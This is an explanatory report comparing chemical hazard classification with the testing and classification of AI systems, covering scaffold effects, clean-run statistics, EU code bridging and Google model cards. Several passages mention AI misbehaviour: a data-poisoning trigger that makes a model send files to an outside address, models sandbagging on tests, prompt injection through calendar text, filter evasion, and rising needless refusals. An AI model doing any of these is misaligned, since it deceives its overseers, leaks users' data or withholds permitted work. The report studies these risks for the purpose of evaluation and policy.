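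Few employees give an office assistant multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3 points don't predict how much less safe the assistant would be with map-reduce. But the underlying fault could do real damage. If an employee asks for an email to a supplier and adds that it must not mention a rival's price, a scaffold that splits up the job might not pass that instruction to the worker that writes the email.

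The averages also hide large differences between models. Compared with answering directly, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. The average change across the models was 0.4 points. The critic scaffold also had opposite effects on two kinds of bias question. When the passage didn't contain the answer, models correctly declined to guess slightly more often (98.6%, up from 96.8%), but when it did, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic apparently made the models more cautious in general, which a buyer could not learn from a single safety score.

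Even testing the right system can be difficult. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a different version of Gemini had produced them. Scoring answers with a simple keyword search for refusals would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. Toxicologists measuring a lethal dose have fewer such problems because death is easy to identify.

### Why the two studies agree

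In both Starace's and Gringras's studies, the effect of a scaffold depended strongly on the model inside it. Scaffolds seem to matter much more in Starace's study because the 28 points are the largest gap for any one model, while Gringras's 2-point margin applies to an average over six models and four benchmarks. Gringras's results for single models are just as varied.

They also measured different things. A scaffold adds little when a model can answer in one reply, as it can with a question about a popular misconception, but finding a figure on an unfamiliar website takes a tool and several steps. Gringras gave ReAct only a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text. About three-quarters of the logged ReAct runs used no tool, so they were close to running the bare model with a longer prompt.

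A bare-model test may therefore be good enough for a chatbot that answers questions in one step, if someone checks the particular model and scaffold. It is poor evidence about an assistant with access to files and email. Neither study measured harmful actions directly, so how much the scaffold affects them is still unknown. The effect could be larger than it is on answers, because the bare model can't take those actions.

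### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice already requires something close to a whole-system test, because providers must evaluate their models with a scaffold and tools that match those they expect customers to use. Samwald and colleagues include products the provider is only considering. Products built on similar models also count if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

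The code also tells providers to use the best available methods to bring out the model's capabilities, such as more computing time, better prompts and further training. Otherwise, a weak scaffold could make a dangerous model look harmless. On the harder GAIA tasks, an evaluator who tried only ReAct would have underestimated Opus 4.7.

Companies vary in how much detail they disclose about their testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published methods of eight companies with the code's requirement. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible limits on the amount of text in hacking tests, and results over five attempts in tests about weapons of mass destruction. Both methods make the tests more likely to reveal the model's abilities, but neither shows what happens when a customer connects the model to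 an inbox.

The requirement is only of limited use to the firm with the office assistant. It applies only to systemic risk, so a test that satisfies the code might not cover a client list sent to the wrong person. The duty also falls on the model's provider, who may never have heard of the firm. And the provider can skip the independent evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which resembles chemical bridging. The firm would still need to test its own combination of files, permissions and tools.

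### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the firm gives the assistant 300 realistic tasks and it never emails confidential data to the wrong person. If the true chance of such a leak were *p* per task, the chance of no leaks in 300 tasks would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual statistical convention, a rate much above 1% is implausible, since it would produce no leaks in 300 tasks less than one time in twenty. A rate of 1% is still just about possible, and would mean about 10,000 leaks in a million tasks. A firm with 300 employees who each give the assistant 15 tasks a day would reach a million tasks in about a working year.

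A handy approximation for the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Bad events in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The true rate after 300 clean runs may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in a thousand. A system that leaks data once in 10,000 tasks would pass the same test 97% of the time and then leak about 100 times in a million tasks. A single leak in the 300 runs, however, would show that the system can leak data.

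The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Running the assistant three times on each of 100 tasks does not give 300 independent runs, because it may fail on the same tasks every time. Starace allows for this by keeping the three attempts at each GAIA question together when calculating the uncertainty. If employees later use the assistant for jobs that the firm never tested, the table doesn't apply.

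AI evaluators have a big advantage over toxicologists because a run can be cheap. A harder GAIA task cost about 20 cents per attempt with Gemini in the plan-first scaffold, based on Starace's figures. Three million attempts at that price would cost $600,000, which a large developer could afford and a firm of ten people could not. Evaluators would also need a reliable automatic way to score the tasks and enough varied tasks to run, and GAIA has only 466.

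### Which AI hazards need the exception

The chemical exception isn't needed for the leak of a client list. The leak depends on the email tool and the files, so evidence on the model alone would not reveal it, and it might happen often enough to show up in a few thousand runs. The same is true of emails to the wrong recipients, made-up contract terms and deleted files. A sound test of the complete system should decide the class for these hazards, as a test of the complete mixture does for acute toxicity.

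When a filter blocks a model's dangerous knowledge, however, the better evidence comes from testing the model without the filter, just as the better evidence about a diluted carcinogen comes from the pure ingredient. Suppose the assistant's model can give usable instructions for growing a pathogen, but a filter on the supplier's servers stops them. The supplier tries 300 times to get the instructions out and fails. Under the ordinary mixture rule, this result would decide the classification, and the product would have no label for biological weapons. Yet one success in 10,000 attempts could be enough for a catastrophe, and an attacker can keep trying.

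The filter should still count, because the customer can't remove it. But the supplier should first have to show that its test was conclusive, as OSHA requires for carcinogens. Several weeks of work by skilled attackers might be conclusive, but three hundred polite requests would not. Testing with skilled attackers is a bit like giving rats the maximum tolerated dose, because both make harm more likely so that a small test can find it. The analogy is imperfect, because nobody can say what the maximum level of attack would be.

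Ingredient evidence, such as an inspection of the training data, could also reveal a hidden trigger. Someone who tampered with the data might have taught the model to send files to an outside address whenever a document contains a certain phrase. Ordinary office tasks won't contain the phrase, so even three million clean runs wouldn't rule out an attack by someone who knows it.

The case for the exception is weaker when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. In their code, Samwald and colleagues tell evaluators to minimise the risk that a model will deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". A model could do this as easily when tested alone as when tested as part of the whole system. Evidence from its training or its internal activity might help detect sandbagging, but another set of questions probably would not.

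Delayed harm is even harder to test for. An assistant might put small errors into contracts, and nobody might notice them until a dispute two years later. A toxicologist who can't wait for tumours to appear in a test of the mixture can often use an older study of the ingredient. But an AI model may be only a few months old, so there may be no older study of it. The firm would have to rely on experts who check samples of the contracts, and on records of what went wrong after earlier releases.

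For the most severe hazards, an AI scheme could borrow the European rule for carcinogens. The more severe test result, whether from the model or the whole system, would set the class. A clean result for the whole system could lower the class only if the supplier showed that the test was conclusive. Some products with excellent filters would carry unjustified warnings, as some plant extracts might without their exemption. That seems acceptable when the hazard is pathogen instructions, but it would be excessive for badly written emails.

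## Inferring a class from a similar system already tested

Suppose the firm has tested its office assistant thoroughly, and a month later the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The test results now describe a system the firm no longer uses. Chemical suppliers have the same problem whenever they change a recipe, and they use the six bridging principles of the GHS to decide whether the old class still applies.

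### The six principles

OSHA allows bridging only when there are enough data on both the individual ingredients and a similar tested mixture. Each bridging principle also has its own conditions.

| Principle | Conditions | Example | Class of the untested mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The diluent is no more toxic than the least toxic original ingredient and should not affect the toxicity of the others | A degreaser with added water | Same as before, or recalculated for acute toxicity |
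| Batching | One manufacturer makes or controls both batches, and nothing suggests a significant variation in toxicity | Monday's and Friday's output of the same bleach | Same as the tested batch |
| Concentration | The tested mixture is in Category 1, and the new one contains more of its Category 1 ingredients | A stronger version of a Category 1 pesticide | Category 1 |
| Interpolation | Three mixtures have identical ingredients, two have tested in the same category, and the third has concentrations between theirs | A cleaner with 10% acid, after tests at 5% and 15% | Same as the two tested mixtures |
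| Substantially similar mixtures | One ingredient replaces another at the same concentration and in the same hazard category, the rest stays essentially the same, and neither ingredient should affect the toxicity of the rest | A detergent with a closely related preservative in place of the old one | Same as the tested mixture |
| Aerosols | The propellant does not affect the mixture's toxicity during spraying | A liquid polish in a spray can | Same as the liquid |

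These rules are cautious. A degreaser with an oral ATE of 200 mg/kg is in Category 3. Adding an equal weight of water halves the poison in each gram, so the ATE should rise to about 400 mg/kg, which is Category 4. The supplier can do that calculation or keep the Category 3 label. For cancer, heritable mutations and harm to reproduction, OSHA does not allow the concentration, interpolation or aerosol rules.

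ECHA's *Guide for enforcement of mixture classification based on bridging principles* (2024) sets out two further restrictions that European inspectors work with. The reference mixture's class must be based on adequate and reliable test data, so a class inferred by bridging can't be used to infer another. A supplier may use only one principle for each hazard class, so it can't argue that a product is a diluted version of something similar to a tested mixture. Aerosols are an exception and can also rely on a second principle.

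### Copies and delivery channels

For an AI system, the closest equivalent of a new batch is another copy with the same weights, scaffold, tools and safeguards, running on a different server. A developer can confirm that two copies of the weights are identical by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the files. If a single number in the weights had changed, the codes would almost certainly differ. Bleach manufacturers have no equally exact way to compare batches. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't compare checksums either, and has to trust the version name.

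The system may change even if its weights don't. The office assistant searches a web that changes every day, and the firm's files change too. The batching rule also covers only what one manufacturer makes or controls, and two firms that add their own tools to the same weights are more like two manufacturers that buy the same acid.

The AI counterpart of an aerosol is a system moved to a new delivery channel, such as from a chat window to a phone line. The system can keep its class if the new channel adds no hazard of its own, which a classifier can check by running the same tasks through both channels. The phone line might fail this check because the output filter was part of the chat app, or because people believe a voice more readily than text.

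### Settings between two tested ones

Some models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash has adjustable "effort levels", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). If a system falls in the same hazard category at its lowest and highest settings, interpolation would put the middle setting in that category too.

This is probably reasonable for abilities. More reasoning usually helps, so a model's hacking score at the middle setting should lie between its scores at the other two. Harmful behaviour may not follow the same pattern. With very little reasoning, the office assistant might never find the client list. With a lot, it might find the list and notice that it is confidential. In between, it might find the list and email it to a supplier. Both tested settings would then look safe while the untested one leaked data.

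A classifier can look for such a peak by running a small test at the middle setting, which costs much less than a full evaluation. Interpolation doesn't cover settings above the highest one tested, so if the supplier later adds a "maximum" level, somebody has to test it.

### Harmless additions and stronger models

Water makes a cleaner weaker because it lowers the concentration of everything else. Adding a calculator to the office assistant doesn't reduce its hazards, since the email tool can still send the same files. An AI version of the dilution rule could therefore keep a system's hazard class the same but never lower it.

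The part of the condition that requires an addition to be no more hazardous than the other parts is easy to check. A calculator meets it, for example, because it can't send, delete or publish anything. It is harder to check that an addition leaves the other parts unaffected. Even a read-only calendar can affect the model, because anyone who can send the employee an invitation can put text into the calendar, and that text enters the model's input.

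The concentration principle is the safest of the six to borrow. If a system is already in the most severe category and the supplier gives it a more capable model, the classifier can leave it there without testing the new version. The worst likely mistake is an unnecessary warning. But the principle needs a fixed top category, and Samwald and colleagues deliberately avoid such a category in the EU's code of practice. A provider that defines tiers of systemic risk must include at least one that its model has not reached. No model can therefore be in the top tier, so the principle would never apply.

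### Replacing one part

According to ECHA, suppliers mainly use the rule for substantially similar mixtures. In this rule, the tested mixture is A + B and the new one is C + B, where each letter can stand for a group of ingredients. ECHA adds that B must be the main source of the hazard, so a supplier can replace only a minor ingredient.

One of ECHA's practical cases is an acidic cleaner. The supplier had a tested cleaner in Category 2 for eye irritation and wanted the same class for a new recipe. (A surfactant is a substance that helps water lift off grease.)

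| Ingredient | Effect on the eyes | Tested cleaner | New cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid 1 | Irritation | 6% | 3% |
| Acid 2 | Irritation | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Acid 3 | Serious damage | 1.2% | None |
| Surfactant 1 | Serious damage | None | 1.7% |
| Surfactant 2 | Serious damage | 1.9% | 0.5% |

ECHA rejects the bridge from the tested cleaner to the new one, although the new one looks milder, with less acid and 2.2% of ingredients that can seriously damage eyes instead of 3.1%. Surfactant 2 is the only such ingredient in both cleaners, so it would have to be B, but its concentration differs between them. The other ingredients add up to 6.2% in one cleaner and 9.9% in the other, and they are not all in the same hazard category. Dilution doesn't work either, because the new cleaner adds surfactant 1. The new cleaner is also acidic enough to be classified as causing serious eye damage unless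 other data show otherwise.

Nobody had tested surfactant 1 together with these acids, and the supplier was asking for a milder class than the acidity alone would give. Both facts support this outcome, though it may seem harsh on a supplier that has reduced most of the hazardous ingredients.

ECHA's other case is a laundry detergent whose supplier relied on four tested detergents at once, none of which contained all three of the new product's eye-damaging surfactants. ECHA does not let suppliers combine several mixtures into one reference. An AI firm might similarly try to rely on one test of the model using email and another of the model searching private files, but neither test would cover an assistant that can find the client list and then send it.

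Most of the office assistant's hazards come from the model. Under ECHA's reading, the firm could therefore infer the assistant's class after replacing the search tool, but not after replacing the model. Replacing the search tool still requires some care. The firm can compare the old and new tools' permissions to see whether they belong in the same category, but this comparison would miss that the old tool returned short summaries and the new one returns whole web pages, which give strangers much more room to influence the model.

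The condition most likely to fail is that the replacement must not affect the other parts. Chemists can often predict from two substances' structures whether they will behave alike, but ECHA is still cautious. It requires surfactants to match exactly and says that fragrances are hard to compare because they contain many chemicals. AI developers have much less theory for making such predictions. In Gringras's experiment, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less sycophantic, so two models with equal scores in one scaffold may behave differently in another.

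The firm could partly check the condition by running the old and new versions of the assistant on the same few hundred tasks. It would record what the unchanged parts do, such as how many emails the assistant sends, to whom, and how often it opens confidential files. If this behavior changes after the firm replaces only the search tool, the tool is affecting the rest of the system and the class shouldn't carry over. Bridging would then still require a test, though a smaller one, whereas for chemicals it can require no new test.

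### The European rule for similar models

The closest rule in force is in the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission has confirmed as adequate. The rule lets a provider skip some of its duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, its large, medium and small models. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. Such a shortcut may soon be badly needed. The people who led the drafting, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

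Samwald and colleagues set three requirements for a "safe reference model". First, either the model was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or the provider has put it through the code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the code, a provider that developed the model is assumed to meet this requirement. Third, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

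The new model must then pass three tests, separately for each systemic risk:

1. The provider does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider can disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
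3. No known difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

A provider whose model passes doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. It also may not have to publish a summary of its report, but it still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. The evaluation organisation METR has written a sample policy for developers based on the code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under this policy, the developer of a similar model runs lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within the established limits, and keeps watching for unexpected abilities.

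The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but gives no number. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 300 benchmark questions correctly. If the new model is equally able and answers another 300, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 4 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 8 points. A safety margin should count this uncertainty against the provider. With only 300 questions, the new model would need to score well below 60% for the provider to be confident that it is no more capable. Treating 66% as equal to 60% because the difference is within the margin of error would instead use the uncertainty in the provider's favour. Reducing the gap that chance could produce to 1 point would take about 18,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answered the same ones.

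If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped. In Campos's example, a serious problem with Opus could remove the basis for skipping that work on both Sonnet and Haiku.

| | Substantially similar mixtures | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A mixture with adequate test data | A fully assessed model, or one on the market before 10 July 2025 |
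| Knowledge of the contents | The ingredients of both mixtures | Enough information about the reference model |
| What must stay the same | The ingredients that drive the hazard | Nothing in particular |
| Evidence of similarity | Old and new ingredients in the same category, at the same concentration | Benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's |
| Effects on other parts | The replacement should not affect the toxicity of the rest | No known difference should materially increase the risk |
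| Result | A hazard category | Fewer duties for one systemic risk |

Under the chemical rule, a supplier compares the ingredients of two mixtures, while under the code, a provider mostly compares the test results of two models. The code's approach is sensible because nobody can list what a trained model contains the way a supplier lists acids and surfactants. The code is stricter in one respect, because the provider must run benchmarks on the new model, while a chemical supplier may not have to test the new mixture.

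But the code is weaker on old references and on interactions. A model from early 2025 can be a reference without the full assessment, whereas ECHA would reject a mixture without good test data, however long it had been on sale. The code also lets a provider replace the whole model, which is usually the main source of the hazard. It excludes only known differences, but under ECHA's rules the supplier couldn't use the new surfactant merely because nobody knew of a problem with it.

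### How Google has relied on earlier tests

Google DeepMind infers results for newer models from earlier ones in its public model cards, although it doesn't invoke the code's rule there. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the framework's main areas as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. A month later, in a case very close to Campos's example, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results for a smaller model, on the grounds that it was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro".

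The company then made bolder inferences, relying on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for three models released between May and July 2026. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (all 2026).

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro (reference) | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
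| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 54.2% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |

Flash-Lite matches or trails the reference on all three, though it did better on a test of office work. Gemini 3.6 Flash is ahead on all three, and it scored 49% on a benchmark of long programming tasks, against 12% for the reference. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model "excels at agents and coding", but found no material increase in the areas its safety framework covers. The company also ran extra hacking tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an "alert threshold" for hacking, a warning level below the critical one.

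Whether 3.6 Flash would pass the code's benchmark test depends on which benchmarks count as relevant. METR lists MLE-Bench among possible tests for the risk of losing control of AI, and the model would fail on that benchmark because a rise of 21 points is hard to call minor.

Google's conclusion may still have been right. In August, the company ran a full set of tests on the next model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level. It could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't combine them into a whole research project without human help. Since 3.7 Flash builds on 3.6 Flash and mostly outscores it, 3.6 Flash was probably below the critical levels too.

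The August tests also found that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the model's help, some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash had mentioned an alert only for hacking. The ability may have grown after 3.1 Pro, the newer tests may have been better at finding it, or 3.1 Pro may already have reached the threshold. Someone classifying the model from the inferred results alone would have had no reason to consider these possibilities.

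In September, Google DeepMind inferred the result for 3.8 Flash from the result for 3.7 Flash. It also reports that the new model did 5.4 points worse on an automated multilingual safety test, though a manual review found that most of the failures were false alarms or not serious. The drop probably has little bearing on weapons, but a firm whose staff write to the office assistant in Polish would have good reason to run its own test before accepting the upgrade.

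Google was bridging from reference models that had all stayed below the critical levels. ECHA reports that European authorities accept bridging from a non-hazardous mixture in some cases but want more confidence in the evidence than usual. This is riskier than bridging from a hazardous mixture, because a mistake may leave the new product with no warning rather than the wrong one. AI developers will usually face this greater risk, since they mostly use bridging to show that a new model is not dangerous.

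The code's six-month deadline also seems long compared with Google's release schedule. Google released 3.5 Flash in May, then 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash by September. At that pace, a provider that lost a reference model could replace the dependent model several times before the deadline.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the firm tested its office assistant when the email tool could only save drafts. In January, the firm lets the assistant email colleagues once an employee has approved the message. In March, it can also email regular suppliers, and in June it can email anyone. In September, the firm drops the approval step for short messages. Each change is small, so a classifier who compares each version only with the previous one might approve all four. But the September version can send a client's details to a stranger without anyone checking, which the tested version couldn't do because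 it couldn't send email at all.

The same can happen with scores. Suppose a hazard category starts at 70%, the tested model scored 62%, and each new release scores 1 point more than the last. If each release becomes the reference for the next, every step looks negligible, and the eighth release reaches 70%. If the tested model remains the reference, the difference is 2 points by the second release and 3 by the third, so somebody should ask for a new test well before the eighth.

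ECHA's rule that a reference must itself have good test data prevents this kind of chain. The code of practice is less clear. It requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped the outside evaluators arguably hasn't. But Samwald and colleagues should expressly rule out such chains, and they don't. In the cards from December 2025 to September 2026, Google always used as its reference a model it had tested for frontier risks.

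The code also removes a regular check from the models that may need it most. Providers must normally update the AI Office on their most capable models every six months, but not if a model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. They must still report if new tools, further training or more computing power change the model materially, but a model may change gradually without any single change seeming material.

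Google's model cards contain a mild example. For each new Flash model from 3.5 to 3.8, the company reports how its rate of refusing harmless requests changed from the previous model. The rate rose every time, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points, or about 3 points in total. That total is only a rough guide, because Google DeepMind changes its tests between cards and warns that the results aren't directly comparable. Needless refusals are more of a nuisance than a danger, but a dangerous tendency could also grow through small increases, and an outsider with only the cards couldn't measure the total.

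To notice drift, a classifier should keep the tested version of the system and a fixed set of tasks, and compare every new release with that version on those tasks. A list of every permission added since the last full test would also help, because the office assistant's changes are obvious when listed together. METR suggests light tests whenever effective computing power doubles, after each later stage of training, and before a model gets new tools. An AI scheme could also limit how many releases or months may pass before the next full test.

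A small firm may not be able to keep the tested version, because the supplier can withdraw an old model at any time. The firm can save the old model's answers and actions on the test tasks and compare new releases with those. Without these records, it has no basis for inferring the new system's class from the old one and should test the whole system again.

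## Calculating a chemical mixture's hazard from its ingredients

Classifying a mixture from its ingredients comes last in the official order, but it is the method suppliers use most, as Karjalainen of ECHA noted in *Mixtures classification* (2014). For acute toxicity, the supplier needs the concentration (C, in per cent) and the ATE of each ingredient. The formula has one term per ingredient, and Σ means that the terms are added up:

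100/ATEmix = Σ(Ci/ATEi)

### Adding up fractions of a lethal dose

Suppose a cleaning liquid contains 20% of ingredient A, with an oral ATE of 100 mg/kg, 30% of ingredient B, with an ATE of 500 mg/kg, and 50% water. A rat that swallows 200 mg/kg of the liquid gets 40 mg/kg of A and 60 mg/kg of B. If a lethal dose is one that kills half the animals, that is 40% of a lethal dose of A and 12% of a lethal dose of B. If these fractions add up, the rat has had 52% of a lethal dose, and a full one would be 200/0.52, or about 385 mg/kg. The formula gives the same answer, since 20/100 + 30/500 = 0.26 and 100/0.26 is about 385, which puts the liquid in Category 4.

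Adding the fractions makes sense if each ingredient acts like a stronger or weaker dilution of the others. A is five times as toxic as B, so 20 grams of A should do as much harm as 100 grams of B. 100 grams of the liquid contains 20 grams of A and 30 grams of B, so it should be as harmful as 130 grams of pure B. Its ATE is therefore 500/1.3, which is again 385.

In general, a dose D of the mixture contains D × Ci/100 of ingredient i, which is D × Ci/(100 × ATEi) of that ingredient's lethal dose. When D is the mixture's own lethal dose, ATEmix, these fractions add up to 1. Multiplying both sides of that equation by 100 and dividing by ATEmix gives the formula.

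Averaging the ATEs directly can seriously understate a mixture's hazard. A mixture of equal parts of two ingredients with ATEs of 10 and 1,000 mg/kg has an average of 505, which would be Category 4, but 20 mg/kg of the mixture already contains a lethal dose of the first ingredient. The formula, which adds reciprocals, gives 19.8 mg/kg, or Category 2. The European Food Safety Authority adds reciprocals in the same way in *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects on the thyroid*, its assessment of pesticide residues in food.

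The supplier can leave ingredients presumed harmless, such as water and sugar, out of the calculation. It can also leave out an ingredient that showed no acute toxicity in a limit test, in which testers give animals a single high dose (2,000 mg/kg by mouth) and look for harm.

A supplier often knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE, because another company owns the test data. OSHA provides stand-in values, each towards the toxic end of its category. For swallowing, they are 0.5 mg/kg for Category 1, 5 for Category 2, 100 for Category 3 and 500 for Category 4.

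In one of Karjalainen's examples, the missing data lead to a more severe label for the same mixture. The mixture contains 40% of an ingredient with a lethal dose of 400 mg/kg and 12% of one with a lethal dose of 30 mg/kg. The formula gives 200 mg/kg, which is Category 3. If the supplier knows only that the ingredients are in Categories 4 and 2, it has to use 500 and 5 mg/kg instead, and the result is 40 mg/kg, which is Category 2.

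### When an ingredient's toxicity is unknown

Suppose the supplier replaces half the water in the cleaning liquid with a thickener that nobody has tested. The liquid is now 20% A, 30% B, 25% thickener and 25% water. The supplier may be able to estimate the thickener's ATE from its effects on people, a test by another route of exposure, or chemicals with a similar structure. OSHA warns that making such an estimate takes a highly trained expert and a lot of technical information.

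Without an estimate, the treatment depends on the amount. If unknown ingredients make up 10% of the mixture or less, the supplier uses the ordinary formula, which in effect counts them as harmless. Above 10%, the supplier has to correct the left-hand side:

(100 − % unknown)/ATEmix = Σ(Ci/ATEi)

For the cleaning liquid, 75/0.26 is about 288 mg/kg, so the product moves from Category 4 to Category 3. In this recipe the category changes once the thickener reaches 22%.

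The correction amounts to leaving out the thickener and classifying the rest. The result is the same as if the thickener itself had an ATE of 288 mg/kg, so the supplier is assuming that the thickener is as toxic as the rest of the liquid, including the water. It could be more toxic. If its true ATE were 5 mg/kg, the liquid's would be 19 mg/kg, which is Category 2. Even if a thickener this toxic made up only 10% of the liquid, a share the supplier may ignore, it would bring the liquid's ATE down to 44 mg/kg.

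The correction is weakest when the known ingredients are harmless. A liquid that is half water and half an untested chemical gets no classification for acute toxicity, because the untested half counts as water too.

For this reason, when a mixture contains 1% or more of an ingredient of unknown acute toxicity and nobody has tested the mixture as a whole, OSHA requires the label and the data sheet to give the percentage that is unknown. The cleaning liquid's label would state that 25% of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown acute oral toxicity, and on the half-water liquid that statement would be the buyer's only hint of a problem.

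Acute toxicity data may also not be enough to assess other hazards. The supplier of one pesticide product calculated its acute toxicity class from the ingredients instead of testing the product on animals. A 2026 European review of the product, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment*, still recorded a data gap because too little was known about repeated exposure to an ingredient that made up more than 10% of it.

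### Extra weight for potent ingredients

Skin damage has no equivalent of the ATE. An ingredient that damages skin is classed as corrosive (Category 1) if the damage is irreversible, or irritant (Category 2) if the skin recovers. The supplier therefore adds up the concentrations of these ingredients, counting each per cent of a corrosive as ten per cent of an irritant.

| Ingredients in the mixture | Class of the mixture |
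|---|---|
| Corrosives add up to 5% or more | Corrosive |
| Corrosives add up to at least 1% but less than 5% | Irritant |
| Irritants add up to 10% or more | Irritant |
| Ten times the corrosives plus the irritants comes to 10% or more | Irritant |

Karjalainen gives the example of a mixture with 7% of an irritant and 0.5% of a corrosive. Neither ingredient alone is enough to classify the mixture as an irritant, but the rule multiplies the corrosive's percentage by ten, and the total, 7 + 10 × 0.5 = 12, is enough. The factor of ten is a convention and is the same for all corrosives, however strong they are.

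The rules for aquatic life account for differences in toxicity within a hazard category. Some insecticides kill fish or water fleas at a thousandth of the concentration of other chemicals in the top acute category, so the GHS gives each substance in that category a multiplying factor, or M-factor. A substance that kills half the test animals at between 0.1 and 1 milligram per litre has an M-factor of 1. Between 0.01 and 0.1 milligrams per litre the factor is 10, and it rises tenfold with each further tenfold drop in concentration. The supplier multiplies the concentration of each of these ingredients by its M-factor and adds the results. If the total is at least 25%, the mixture goes into the top acute category. For example, a product containing 0.5% of an insecticide with an M-factor of 100 has a total of at least 50%, so it goes into that category.

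A similar sum applies to long-term harm, with lower categories for mixtures that don't reach Category 1. Karjalainen works through a mixture with 1% of a substance whose M-factor is 10 and 3% of another whose M-factor is 1. The acute total is 13%, so the mixture needs no acute warning. For long-term harm, the first substance scores 10%, which is too little for Category 1. In the test for Category 2, its score is multiplied by ten. Adding 13% of less hazardous ingredients brings the total to 113%, which is far above the limit, so the mixture needs a warning about long-term harm.

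### Strong acids and other exceptions

Adding up concentrations does not work for strong acids and bases, because many of them damage skin at less than 1%. OSHA tells classifiers to use the mixture's pH instead. If there is no other information, a mixture with a pH of 2 or less, or 11.5 or more, counts as corrosive.

The two methods can give very different results. Water with 0.4% hydrochloric acid is corrosive by its pH of about 1, but the weighted sum counts the acid as 4%, which is too little to classify the solution even as an irritant. The pH can exaggerate the danger, since a weak solution contains so little acid that a small amount of alkali would neutralise it. A supplier can use this low "acid reserve" to argue for a milder class, but must confirm it with other data, preferably from a suitable laboratory test.

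OSHA also advises particular care with phenols, aldehydes, surfactants and inorganic salts. If adding up concentrations doesn't work for one of these ingredients, that ingredient alone decides the mixture's class. A corrosive ingredient makes the whole mixture corrosive at 1% or more, and an irritant makes it an irritant at 3% or more.

### How little of an ingredient counts

A supplier can't trace every impurity in a product, so the rules set cut-off values. For acute toxicity, OSHA counts ingredients that make up at least 1% of the mixture. An ingredient below 1% also counts if there is reason to suspect it will affect the classification, which is most likely with ingredients in Categories 1 and 2. If 0.5% of a product is a poison with an ATE of 1 mg/kg and the rest is water, the product's ATE is 200 mg/kg. That puts it in Category 3, but a supplier who applied only the 1% cut-off would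 give it no warning. In Europe the normal cut-off for ingredients in Categories 1 to 3 is 0.1%, so the poison would be counted.

For aquatic hazards, the cut-off is lower for more potent substances. According to REACH Online, the cut-off for substances in the top categories is generally 0.1% divided by the M-factor. A substance with an M-factor of 100 therefore counts towards the mixture's classification at 0.001% or more, which is 10 grams per tonne.

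Some other hazards have limits that trigger a classification directly. These are the European ones that Karjalainen lists:

| Ingredient | Limit in Category 1 | Limit in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogen or mutagen | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful to reproduction | 0.3% | 3% |
| Harmful to specific organs | 10% | 10% |

The limit is 0.1% for strong skin allergens and 1% for other skin allergens. A mixture is in Category 2 for organ damage if it contains between 1% and 10% of an ingredient in Category 1 for organ damage.

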